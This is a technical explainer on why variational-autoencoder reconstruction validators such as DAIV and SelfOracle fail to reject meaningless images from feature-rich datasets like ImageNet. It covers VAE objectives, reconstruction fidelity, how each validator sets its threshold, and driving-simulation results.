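# Why out-of-distribution validators based on variational autoencoder reconstruction fail on feature-rich image datasets

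## Input validators for image classifiers and the variational autoencoder

An input validator for an image classifier is a program that accepts or rejects images, either before the classifier labels them or independently of it. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) describes one called DAIV, which is built around a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks that compress an image to a short code and rebuild the image from that code. DAIV separated handwritten digits from pictures of clothing almost perfectly. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) reports a test of DAIV and a similar validator, SelfOracle, on test images for a classifier of everyday photographs from the ImageNet collection. Both validators accepted every image, including some that people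 judged meaningless.

### Why a classifier needs a separate check

Programmers usually protect a function with a precondition, a test that the input must pass before the function does its work. Riccio and Tonella give the example of a square-root routine that raises an error when it receives a negative number. Dola and colleagues describe the usual structure, in which a component checks its input and then runs either its normal code or code that handles invalid data.

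A neural network that classifies images has no branch that rejects invalid input. The image enters as an array of numbers, each layer transforms the numbers it receives, and the last layer produces one score for each label on a fixed list. The network processes any array of the right shape. In Riccio and Tonella's example, a classifier of animal pictures receives a photograph of a car and returns the name of an animal instead of an error, because every label on its list is an animal.

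Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, trace the gap to the closed-set assumption, which is that every object the classifier encounters will belong to a class in its training data. In their example, training images for self-driving cars mostly show things common in cities, such as cars and pedestrians. A kangaroo may therefore be an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one unlikely to come from the source that produced the training data. The model cannot flag it without a separate mechanism.

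Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, considered using the network's own confidence as a warning in networks that steer cars, but decided against it. They argue that the usual confidence measure, the softmax probability (the output scores rescaled to add up to one), is unreliable in complex networks, and that a check that reads a network's internals needs full access to that network. They compared the incoming image with the training images instead. Their check therefore works with any driving network, but it has no information about the task, so it cannot distinguish the image properties that matter for the label from those that don't.

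### Filtering tests and guarding a running system

In software testing, validators filter out invalid inputs. Collecting and labelling new photographs is expensive, so researchers have built test input generators, which create images intended to make a classifier err. An error on such an image counts against the classifier only if the image is valid, meaning that someone who knows the domain can confidently assign it one of the task's labels. If a generator turns a handwritten 5 into a white square, for example, the classifier's wrong answer does not show a fault.

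Dola and colleagues ran three generators against eight digit classifiers, and their validator rejected 42% of the resulting images on average. Invalid tests waste developers' time, since they must sort real failures from meaningless ones by hand. They also distort neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates, which testers take as a sign of thoroughness. On a small digit classifier with 52 neurons, the first 100 valid images from one generator reached a coverage of 0.692, and adding the first 100 invalid images raised it to 0.808. However, Dola and colleagues did not ask people to judge the images, so it is unclear how many of them a person would have rejected.

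In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two assessors judged digits from a generative model. They accepted 11 of 25 when the method did not restrict the model's codes and 80% at the best setting, so even with restrictions a tester needs a way to remove the rest. VAE-based validators are still used for this. *XMutant* (2025), which presents a newer test generator, uses SelfOracle alongside human assessors to check the generated images. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) combines thirteen image measures, including the VAE's training loss.

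A validator can also screen the inputs to a deployed classifier. Dola and colleagues proposed, as future work, a "defensive" network in which an OOD detector examines each input first. The classifier labels the inputs the detector accepts, and the system returns an error for the rest. They did not test this design.

SelfOracle was originally a validator of this kind. Stocco and colleagues trained autoencoders on camera images from a simulated car in normal conditions, then introduced night, rain or snow and checked for a rise in the reconstruction error, the pixel difference between an image and its rebuilt version. Over 72 simulations, SelfOracle predicted 77% of crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal driving. This is evidence that the idea can work, but the nominal data, the images from the same source as the training set,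 all came from one driving simulator and varied far less than photographs of a thousand kinds of object.

The consequences of a mistake also differ between the two uses. In testing, wrongly accepting an image wastes some of the tester's time and may lead to a false fault report, while wrongly rejecting one loses a test. On the road, a missed warning may lead to a fatal crash, while a false alarm, as Stocco and colleagues note, mainly causes the driver discomfort.

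### The variational autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image into a code, a list of numbers much shorter than the list of pixels, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. Training adjusts both networks until the rebuilt images resemble the originals. The code is too short to store every pixel, so a good reconstruction depends on regularities that the training images share.

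A plain autoencoder gives each image a single code, which is a point in the latent space. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) points out that nothing then prevents the codes from gathering in isolated clusters with large empty regions between them. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the VAE, whose encoder instead produces a small cloud of possible codes for each image. Training pulls all the clouds towards one standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction.

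An image passes through a VAE in three steps:

1. The encoder reads the image and outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each number in the code.
2. The program draws a random number $\varepsilon$ from the standard normal distribution for each position and forms the code $z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$.
3. The decoder reads $z$ and outputs a probability distribution over images. The mean of that distribution serves as the rebuilt image.

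Drawing the noise separately in the second step leaves $\mu$ and $\sigma$ in ordinary arithmetic, so the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in the encoder's weights would alter the result.

For each training image $x$, training adjusts the weights so as to increase this quantity:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi;x) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x|z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

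The encoder's weights are $\phi$ and the decoder's are $\theta$. The encoder maps the image $x$ to a distribution over codes, $q_\phi(z|x)$, and $p(z)$ is the standard normal distribution. The term $p_\theta(x|z)$ is the probability density that the decoder assigns to the original image given the code $z$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over codes drawn from $q_\phi(z|x)$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise.

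The left-hand term rewards accurate reconstruction. *Mathematics of Data Science* shows that if the decoder outputs a normal distribution with a fixed variance $\tau^2$ around the reconstructed image, this term equals, up to a constant, $-1/(2\tau^2)$ times the average squared pixel difference between the original and reconstructed images. Raising the term therefore reduces the pixel error.

The right-hand term keeps the codes close to the standard normal distribution. Kingma and Welling give an exact formula for it, in which each number in the code contributes $\frac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log\sigma^2)$. The contribution is zero when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, and about 3.8 when $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. A code that lies far from the centre and has a small $\sigma$ therefore lowers the total unless the gain in pixel accuracy outweighs this penalty. A smaller variance $\tau^2$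 gives pixel errors more weight relative to the penalty.

The objective can also be interpreted in terms of probability, which explains why researchers turned to VAEs to detect unfamiliar images. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) shows that $\mathcal{L}$ never exceeds the logarithm of the probability density that the whole model assigns to the image, so it is usually called the evidence lower bound. Maximising it approximately maximises the density that the model assigns to the training images. It therefore seems natural to expect a low density and a poor reconstruction for images from a different distribution.

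The variational autoencoder's training objective is summed over the training images only and has no term that penalises good reconstruction of other images, so it does not require the model to reconstruct out-of-distribution images poorly. The objective also does not use the classifier's labels.

A VAE-based validator scores an image by how well the VAE reconstructs it and rejects the image if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. DAIV and SelfOracle use different scores and set the threshold differently, but both assume that valid inputs are those that resemble the training data, that the VAE reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly, and that a threshold that works on the examples used to set it also works on other inputs.

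### Datasets and test input generators

Six image datasets recur in the evidence. Three supply the classifiers and their nominal data. When DAIV's threshold is set, the other three serve as anomalous datasets, which are examples of what a validator should reject.

| Dataset | What the images show | Images | Size in pixels | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, centred on black | 70,000 | 28 × 28, grey | Classifier's data |
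| Fashion-MNIST | Clothing, shoes and bags | 70,000 | 28 × 28, grey | Anomalous dataset for MNIST |
| SVHN | Digits from photographs of house numbers | 600,000 | 32 × 32, colour | Classifier's data |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs of animals and vehicles | 60,000 | 32 × 32, colour | Anomalous dataset for SVHN |
| ImageNet | Photographs of objects in 1,000 classes | 1,431,167 | about 225 × 225 in most classifiers, colour | Classifier's data |
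| CelebA | Faces of celebrities | over 200,000 | resized to match ImageNet | Anomalous dataset for ImageNet |

*Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) introduced a dataset of an online shop's product pictures in exactly the same format as MNIST, so that a program written for one would run on the other. The shared format also makes it convenient for setting a threshold, because a VAE accepts only images of the size it was built for. CIFAR-10, which has 6,000 images in each of ten classes (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*), likewise shares a format with SVHN. CelebA comes from *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) and covers about ten thousand people, according to *Feature Level Fusion from Facial Attributes for Face Recognition* (2019).

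An MNIST image consists of 784 numbers, while an ImageNet image at the size in the table consists of about 152,000. ImageNet's photographs, which came from Flickr and other search engines (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*), are also more varied than the images in the digit collections. Riccio and Tonella call such a dataset feature-rich, meaning that it contains a great variety of low-level features, such as edges, colours, textures and other local properties that do not identify what an image shows. There is no agreed measure of this richness.

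Dola and colleagues chose MNIST and SVHN partly to avoid a known weakness of generative models. Earlier research had found that a model trained on CIFAR-10 can assign higher densities to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, and that models trained on MNIST or SVHN do not have this problem. The choice affects how much the near-perfect separation of digits from clothing proves.

Riccio and Tonella sort the tools that generate the test images into three families by how each tool represents an image. Most tools start from a seed, an existing image with a known label, and rely on the assumption that a small change to the image doesn't change its label.

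DeepXplore and DLFuzz generate images by altering the pixels of a seed image. DeepXplore brightens or darkens the whole image, covers part of it with a patch of random pixels, or changes the values inside random squares. DLFuzz adds noise that people can hardly see. Neither tool can produce images that differ much from their seeds, and DeepXplore's lighting change turned some seeds almost entirely white or black.

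Some test generators sample images from a generative model, such as a VAE's decoder. Sinvad adds a random value to one number in the latent code, and Feature Perturbations changes the output of the generative network's first layers. The resulting images can be quite unlike any seed, but they tend to share the features of the training data, so Riccio and Tonella were not surprised that validators trained on the same data accept them.

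DeepJanus generates test images by editing a drawn model of the input. It converts a handwritten digit into a vector drawing, moves the control points of its curves, and converts the drawing back into pixels. This works well where a good drawn model exists. Riccio and Tonella found none for complex photographs, so their ImageNet tests came only from the four tools that alter pixels or sample a generative model.

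## Valid inputs and in-distribution inputs

DAIV and SelfOracle use an image's resemblance to the training data as a stand-in for a person's judgement of whether it is valid. This works for most ordinary images but fails for some others. How much the failures matter depends on the validator's purpose.

### The definition of validity

Riccio and Tonella consider an image valid if a domain expert can confidently label it, so validity depends on the task. A sharp photograph of a car, for example, is valid for a vehicle classifier but not for an animal classifier. Validity also depends on who judges. On house-number images from SVHN, Riccio and Tonella's two assessors agreed in only 68% to 76% of cases, depending on the tool that generated the images, and the rest were discarded.

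Validity and realism are different properties. A digitally altered picture of a dog may look very unrealistic but still be a valid input to an animal classifier, because anyone can recognise the animal. An entirely realistic photograph of a car is invalid for the same classifier, which has no correct label for it.

Validity also does not guarantee that an image has kept its seed's label. If a generator alters a 5 until people read it as a 6, the image is valid, but a classifier that answers 6 is correct. People judged 90% of the house numbers that Sinvad generated to be valid, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit. A validator scores an image without information about its seed, so it cannot detect a change of label.

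Whether an image is in-distribution depends on where it is likely to have come from, not on whether anyone can read it. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, describe two ways in which new images can differ from the training data:

- In a covariate shift, the images change but the labels do not. If $x$ is an image and $y$ its label, then $P_{tr}(x) \neq P_{te}(x)$ while $P_{tr}(y|x) = P_{te}(y|x)$, where $tr$ stands for the training data and $te$ for the new data. Blurred photographs of dogs are an example, provided that people can still see the dogs.
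- In a semantic shift, the new images belong to classes that do not appear in the training data, such as cars for the animal classifier.

Researchers disagree about whether a covariate shift makes an image OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for OOD detectors, counts a blurry photo of a dog as in-distribution because "dog" is still one of the training labels, which brings "in-distribution" close in meaning to "valid". *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) also argues that detectors should tolerate such images, because machine learning aims to generalise beyond the training data. DAIV and SelfOracle, however, compare pixels, so a change in appearance can lower an image's score even when its label is obvious.

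### Four images

The grid below classifies images by a person's verdict and by their features. Three of its examples come from Riccio and Tonella's experiments or from MNIST.

| | Features common in the training data | Features absent from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | An ordinary handwritten digit | A readable digit on a slightly grey background |
| **Invalid** | A patchwork of natural textures with no recognisable object | Random noise |

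A person and a distribution check both accept the ordinary digit and reject the noise. *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020), which introduced the generator, points out that most random grey images of MNIST's size look like static and only a tiny fraction of possible images are meaningful. The classifier's own confidence can't be relied on to reject noise, since it is fairly easy to construct a noise-like image that a network confidently labels as a cheetah.

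The pixel-altering tools DeepXplore and DLFuzz produced the digit on the grey background. People read such digits easily, but every MNIST background is completely black. The VAE was therefore never trained on grey backgrounds, and the grey covers most of the image. Both validators tended to give these images poor scores and wrongly rejected many of them.

Riccio and Tonella generated the patchwork by running Sinvad's search on ImageNet with BigGAN, a large image generator, in place of Sinvad's usual VAE. Assessors found no real-world object in the image, and Riccio and Tonella describe it as an incoherent patch of disparate elements. Both validators accepted it because its low-level features occur throughout ImageNet.

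Riccio and Tonella call the patchwork in-distribution for the VAEs, but someone collecting photographs of objects would be unlikely to produce it. Judged by its source, it is OOD, and the VAE's score misclassifies it. The example is therefore evidence against the VAE's estimate of the distribution more than against the idea of using the distribution to judge validity. A clearer example of an invalid, in-distribution image is a real digit that nobody can read with confidence. In *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024) found a few test images in the original datasets whose identity was similarly doubtful.

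### The case for using the training distribution

Dola and colleagues justify the stand-in by the way a network acquires its behaviour. Their argument has four steps:

1. A neural network generally has no written specification. The training examples take its place and represent what the network should do.
2. Developers expect the network's accuracy to carry over to other inputs from the distribution that the examples represent. Dola and colleagues identify this distribution with the set of valid inputs, $V$. They express the goal as $Pr(\mathcal{N}(i) = \mathcal{S}(i) \mid i \in V) \geq 1 - \epsilon$, where $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the network's answer to input $i$, $\mathcal{S}(i)$ is the intended answer and $\epsilon$ is the error rate that the developer will tolerate.
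3. High accuracy on $V$ guarantees nothing elsewhere. Where the density of the training data is low, the classifier had too few examples to learn from.
4. A generative model trained on the same data can estimate that density, so a program can reject the images to which the model assigns low values.

So a validator should reject the digit on the grey background even though anyone can read it, because there is no evidence that the classifier can. Engineers of safety-critical systems reason similarly. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They treat an image as a threat if it meets the intended operating conditions but lies outside the training distribution, because the training set may not cover all of those conditions.

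The same study also casts doubt on the second step. Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 synthetic training images of a public runway dataset against their system's intended operating conditions, such as the aircraft's angle and distance from the runway, and only 64% met them. They removed the rest before training. A developer who kept them would have a training distribution wider than the intended domain, and a validator built on it would tend to accept images that the system was not meant to handle.

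The third step is a sound warning but only a rough guide to where a classifier will fail. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every image from an OOD set and accepts every image from the classifier's own test set. They then counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught. When the OOD images showed new classes, every rejection was right, because the classifier had no correct label to choose. But the detector still missed more than 7% of the errors in the median experiment, because classifiers also make mistakes on familiar data. When the OOD images were blurred, brightened or otherwise altered versions of familiar ones, the detector also rejected many that the classifier had labelled correctly.

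Guérin and colleagues also show that it is hard to say where a distribution ends. As they brightened CIFAR-10's test images in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%. These figures don't mark a point at which the images become OOD, so whoever builds a detector has to choose one.

### Sinvad and human perception

If a VAE learned which images people find meaningful, the gap between distribution and validity would matter less. The 2020 Sinvad paper has the most direct evidence that a VAE can learn this. It compares two runs of the same search on MNIST, both from random starting points, one over pixels and the other over the VAE's latent codes. Both searches met their numerical target about equally well, but the pixel search produced an image with no overall structure, while the latent search produced something that looked like a digit.

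The 2024 paper tested the idea with people. The reasoning was that a search over all possible pixel values can fool a classifier with noise that doesn't change the image's meaning. A search limited to meaningful images can't do this, so an image it finds that confuses the classifier should confuse people too.

Kang and colleagues took 100 real images from MNIST and 100 from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters. From each image, they used Sinvad to generate one on the classifier's boundary between two labels, such as 7 and 9. They also applied two standard pixel-altering attacks to the same starting image, using the same two labels. About 300 people per dataset rated how much an image looked like each of the two labels, from 1 to 5. The confusion score was five minus the difference between the two ratings, so an image rated 5 for "7" and 1 for "9" scores 1, and an image rated 3 for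 both scores 5.

Sinvad's version was the most confusing in 55% of the MNIST comparisons and 58% of the EMNIST ones, which also included the real image. Its advantage over the nearest rival was statistically significant, with a small to medium effect. Static would also score 5, because both labels would be rated 1, so Kang and colleagues added the two ratings as a check. The ratings should total about 6 for a clear digit and about 2 for static. Sinvad's images averaged 6.12 on MNIST and 6.55 on EMNIST, against 6.24 and 6.44 for real images, and neither difference was significant.

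This is good evidence that a VAE's decoder produces images that look like characters, but weaker evidence that those images are valid. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the confusion score does not measure validity directly. The two can conflict, because if people cannot decide whether an image is a 7 or a 9, they cannot confidently give it one label, so it is invalid by Riccio and Tonella's definition. The raters also saw only handwritten characters, not photographs. Finally, a validator relies on a VAE reconstructing meaningless images badly, which is the converse of what the study tested.

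### Meaning and pixels

Riccio and Tonella mainly object that people judge whether an image belongs to the domain by its meaning, while the validators check whether its low-level features occur in the training data. For example, adding grey to an image's background changes many pixels but not its meaning, and rearranging the parts of a photograph can destroy its meaning while leaving most of its textures intact.

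OOD detectors that do not use VAEs can have the same problem. Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors that use a trained classifier's outputs or internal features. To separate the effect of new classes from that of unusual style, they collected 31,807 images of 637 classes that are not among the classifier's labels but otherwise resemble its ImageNet training images. They compared these with unusual renditions of familiar ImageNet classes, matching the two groups by distance from the nearest training image. The more recent detectors were more sensitive to familiar classes in an unusual style than to new classes. In one case, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich did not change the classifier's answer but sharply worsened the scores of two detectors.

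*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes outliers, which may be rare members of the training distribution, from images that come from another distribution. Either kind of image can have a low density. An oddly written but genuine 7 may be an outlier, and rejecting it because it is rare would remove a valid test.

### Why an exact density would not be enough

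Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that a better estimate of the density would not fix such failures, which many researchers blame on imperfect models. They start from the principle that if a program knew the exact distribution, its verdict on an object should not depend on how the object is recorded, provided that the recording loses no information. Verdicts based on density violate this principle, because density measures probability per unit of volume, and a change of coordinates stretches some regions and squeezes others.

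Suppose an image is a single pixel whose brightness $x$ lies between 0 and 1, with density $p_X(x) = 2x$. Bright images are common and dark ones rare. A camera might record $z = x^2$ or $z = x^4$ instead of $x$. Either formula can be undone exactly, so the recordings carry the same information. The density of the recorded number is

$$p_Z(z) = p_X(x)\left|\frac{dz}{dx}\right|^{-1}$$

which gives these values for a dark image and a bright one:

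| Recorded number | Density for the dark image ($x = 0.1$) | Density for the bright image ($x = 0.9$) | Image with the lower density |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.2 | 1.8 | Dark |
| $x^2$ | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| $x^4$ | 50 | 0.62 | Bright |

Depending on the camera, a rule that rejects low densities would reject the dark image, reject the bright image, or treat both alike. More generally, Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, some reversible change of coordinates gives every point any density we choose. They also prove that in two or more dimensions, another such change can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

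They also construct an example with ordinary colour values. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A person looking at the picture would see the white pixels as anomalies. But the black pixels are spread over a volume of colour values a thousand times larger than the white pixels occupy, so both have a density of about 0.001. The rule flags only the dark grey pixels, because their density is 0.0001.

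The argument proves that misleading coordinates exist, but not that the pixel values of photographs are among them. It also assumes that the training distribution gives every possible image a density above zero. If anomalies had a density of exactly zero, no change of coordinates could hide them. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even the slightest random noise in the data removes regions of zero density. The validators at issue use scores based on reconstruction rather than an exact density, but these scores also depend on how the image is recorded, since a squared pixel difference changes when the brightness scale does.

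Le Lan and Dinh propose dividing the density by that of a second, background distribution. The stretching factor appears in both densities and cancels, so the ratio is the same in every coordinate system. This method requires specifying in advance how anomalies are distributed. DAIV's anomalous dataset is a guess at that distribution, but DAIV uses it only to set the threshold, so it doesn't change the order in which DAIV ranks images.

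### Which argument fits which use

Dola and colleagues' argument best fits a guard in front of a deployed classifier, where the operator must be able to vouch for each answer and rejecting a readable digit loses only that answer. Even there, Guérin and colleagues would judge the guard by the classifier errors it stops rather than by how well it recognises out-of-distribution data. Dario and colleagues check the operating conditions and the image's resemblance to the training data before the network runs, then look for signs of an error in the network's internal values.

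Riccio and Tonella's definition is suited to filtering tests. Testers generate images largely to find out whether a classifier works beyond its original dataset. A classifier that misreads a legible digit because the background is slightly grey has a fault worth reporting, and a validator that rejects the image hides that fault.

The exception is the defensive network that Dola and colleagues proposed, in which a guard keeps rejected images from reaching the classifier. They would therefore test the classifier only on images that the guard accepts, and test the guard on a wider range. In this design, the training distribution is also the right filter for the classifier's tests.

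A validator should reject the patchwork whether it tests for valid inputs or for in-distribution inputs. Nobody can label the image, and the training data provides no evidence that the classifier's output on it would be meaningful. DAIV and SelfOracle accepted it, which was an error by both standards.

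## Reconstruction fidelity and how two validators use it

DAIV and SelfOracle both accepted the patchwork of textures, but they scored it differently. SelfOracle's score depends only on the difference between the image and its reconstruction. DAIV's score also depends on how precise the decoder's prediction was, so two images with identical pixel differences can receive different scores from DAIV.

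### Reconstruction error

Stocco and colleagues define SelfOracle's reconstruction error as the average squared pixel difference:

$$d(x,x') = \frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,c}\big(x_{c,i,j} - x'_{c,i,j}\big)^2$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is the rebuilt one, $W$ and $H$ are the width and height, and $C$ is the number of colour channels (one for grey images, three for colour). If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, a rebuilt image that is off by 0.1 at every pixel has an error of 0.01. So does one in which 99% of the pixels are perfect and the other 1% are white instead of black. In an MNIST digit, that 1% is about eight pixels, which may be enough to turn one digit into another.

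Reconstruction error also has no natural scale. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for OOD detection in reinforcement learning, advises against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal, because expressive autoencoders can sometimes reconstruct OOD inputs with low error.

### Reconstruction probability and fidelity

Some pixels are much harder to predict than others, and the reconstruction error ignores this. An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, proposed a score that takes it into account. Their decoder outputs two numbers for each pixel, a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ (a standard deviation), instead of a single brightness. The program computes the score in three steps:

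1. The program draws several codes from the distribution that the encoder outputs for the image.
2. For each code, the decoder outputs $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for every pixel.
3. The program calculates how probable the original image is under those predictions and averages the result over the codes.

The result estimates $\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}[\log p_\theta(x|z)]$, the reconstruction term in the VAE's training objective. An and Cho call it the reconstruction probability. Riccio and Tonella call DAIV's version reconstruction fidelity and describe it as the negative of two losses, one for the reconstruction error and one for the predicted variance.

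The penalty for a single pixel contains both parts. If the pixel's original value is $x$, the penalty is

$$\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log\sigma$$

plus a constant of about 0.92 that is the same for every pixel. The fidelity of an image is high when the sum of these penalties is low. The table gives the penalty, without the constant, for three sizes of error and three spreads.

| Pixel error | Spread 0.01 | Spread 0.1 | Spread 0.3 |
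|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.61 | −2.30 | −1.20 |
| 0.1 | 45.39 | −1.80 | −1.15 |
| 0.3 | 445.39 | 2.20 | −0.70 |

An error of 0.3 gives a loss of 2.20 when the decoder predicts a spread of 0.1, but only −0.70 when it predicts 0.3. At the wider spread, the losses for a perfect pixel and one that is off by 0.3 differ by just 0.5. A decoder that predicts wide spreads therefore gives badly rebuilt images nearly the same score as well rebuilt ones. The $\log\sigma$ term stops the decoder from predicting wide spreads everywhere, since they raise the loss on accurate pixels.

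For a given error, the spread that gives the lowest loss equals the size of the error. Training therefore pushes each spread towards the typical error on training images with similar codes. Every MNIST digit has black corners, so the decoder can predict them with a very small spread, and even a faint grey tint there is heavily penalised. A short code cannot specify every blade of grass in a photograph, so wide spreads lower the loss, and large errors are penalised only lightly. An and Cho intended this behaviour, because a large difference in a highly variable quantity may be normal. Wide spreads may also have helped meaningless images get good scores from DAIV's VAE on ImageNet, but Riccio and Tonella do not report the spreads that their decoder predicted, so it is unclear how much this contributed.

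If the spread is the same for every pixel and every image, the penalty depends only on the squared error, and the two scores rank images in the same order. In *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions*, Ebmeier, Ludwig and colleagues (2025) tested whether predicting the spread helps. They trained VAEs on sensor readings from home solar heating systems and looked for faults in systems that were not in the training data. Predicted spreads accounted for most of the improvement on these new systems. But the readings are time series rather than images, and the researchers had to modify the training objective because learning the spreads directly can make training unstable.

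An and Cho tested their method by training a VAE on nine of the ten handwritten digits in MNIST and checking whether it gave worse scores to the digit they had left out. They measured success by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores worse than a randomly chosen normal image, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The VAE reached 0.917 when the missing digit was 0 and 0.921 when it was 2, and it beat a plain autoencoder on nine of the ten digits. But the AUROC was only 0.136 when the missing digit was 1, so the VAE usually gave the unfamiliar 1s better scores than the digits it had trained on. An and Cho attribute this to the shape of a 1, a single vertical stroke that the VAE had learned from other digits.

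An and Cho also argue that a threshold is easier to set for a probability than for an error, because "a 1% probability is always a 1% for any data". This holds when each pixel is either black or white. For continuous brightness values, the score is a density, which can exceed one and changes with the units of measurement, as Le Lan and Dinh's camera example illustrates. An and Cho themselves chose their thresholds by trying them on validation data.

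### The likelihood under the whole VAE

Neither score is the likelihood that the whole VAE assigns to an image. That likelihood is an average over all possible codes, weighted by the standard normal distribution $p(z)$:

$$p_\theta(x) = \int p_\theta(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz$$

The reconstruction scores use only codes that the encoder produced for this image. They measure how well the decoder can reconstruct the image from a suitable code, however unusual that code is.

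For example, suppose the encoder gives an unfamiliar image a code in which ten numbers have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while the rest match the standard normal distribution. Each of the ten adds about 3.8 to the Kullback–Leibler term, which measures how far the code distribution is from $p(z)$. If the decoder still rebuilds the image well, the fidelity is high, but the evidence lower bound is about 38 lower because it subtracts the Kullback–Leibler term.

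*Variational autoencoders for anomaly detection in choice modelling datasets* (2026) adds the Kullback–Leibler term missing from An and Cho's score, so its detector penalises an unusual latent code as well as a poor reconstruction.

The distinction weakens the case for DAIV. Dola and colleagues justify rejecting an image on the grounds that training data is sparse around it, but DAIV's score omits the part of the lower bound that penalises unusual latent codes. An image can therefore get a high score from DAIV even if the VAE would almost never generate it.

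Generative models are known to assign high likelihood to some unfamiliar data. Ebmeier and colleagues argue that this problem concerns the likelihood under the whole model and does not transfer directly to their reconstruction score. However, they use the score to find faults in a familiar kind of system, so their argument is less reassuring for images from an entirely different source.

### How DAIV sets its threshold

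DAIV uses An and Cho's kind of VAE and needs a second image collection to decide how low a score must be for rejection. The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer trains a VAE on the classifier's training set.
2. The developer chooses an anomalous dataset whose images have the same dimensions as the nominal data but show different categories of things.
3. The VAE scores images from both datasets.
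4. A program tries a range of thresholds and keeps the one with the highest F-measure.
5. DAIV rejects any new image whose fidelity is below the threshold and accepts the rest.

The F-measure combines precision, $P$, and recall, $R$:

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision is the share of rejected images that come from the anomalous dataset, and recall is the share of the anomalous dataset that DAIV rejects. A threshold that rejects almost everything has high recall but low precision, while a very lenient threshold has high precision but low recall.

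The anomalous dataset affects only the threshold, so it cannot correct the VAE's mistakes. If the VAE scores a meaningless image above most of the nominal images, any threshold that rejects the meaningless image also rejects most of the nominal ones.

### How SelfOracle sets its threshold

SelfOracle does not need an anomalous dataset. Its decoder outputs a single image without spreads, and its threshold comes from the nominal data alone:

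1. The developer trains a VAE to minimise the pixel error on the classifier's training set.
2. The program computes the reconstruction error of every nominal image.
3. It fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to those errors.
4. The developer chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate, which is the share of nominal images that the validator may wrongly reject.
5. The program finds the error that leaves exactly that share of the curve above it, and rejects new images with larger errors.

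Stocco and colleagues chose the gamma distribution because a sum of squared errors approximately follows it if each pixel's error is normally distributed. In their example, the fitted curve has a shape parameter of 15. A false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold at about 1.7 times the average nominal error, and a rate of 0.01% puts it at about 2.25 times.

If the curve fits well, the method keeps the false alarm rate on nominal data close to the chosen rate, but it does not guarantee that the validator will reject any given share of invalid images, because the calculation does not use them.

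### What SelfOracle predicted in driving simulations

Stocco and colleagues tested three driving networks on three simulated tracks. In runs with altered conditions, the intensity of darkness, rain, snow and fog rose and fell. SelfOracle averaged the reconstruction errors over several consecutive frames so that a single odd image would not trigger an alarm.

With the false-alarm rate set to 5%, the VAE version of SelfOracle raised an alarm in 405 of the 526 three-second windows before a crash or departure, or 77%. The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal driving, but the detailed results show 4.6%. In the altered conditions, SelfOracle raised 1,027 false alarms, so only 28% of its alarms came before a crash or departure. Setting the rate to 1% reduced the measured rate in normal driving to 0.2%, but SelfOracle then caught only 56% of the windows before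 a crash or departure.

Other results from the same experiment make it hard to credit the VAE in particular. An autoencoder with a single hidden layer caught 72% of the windows at the 5% setting and 60% at the 1% setting, about as many as the VAE. A convolutional autoencoder, built from layers designed for images, caught less than 4% even at the 5% setting. SelfOracle did clearly better than DeepRoad, an earlier method that caught 33% by comparing image features from a pretrained classifier.

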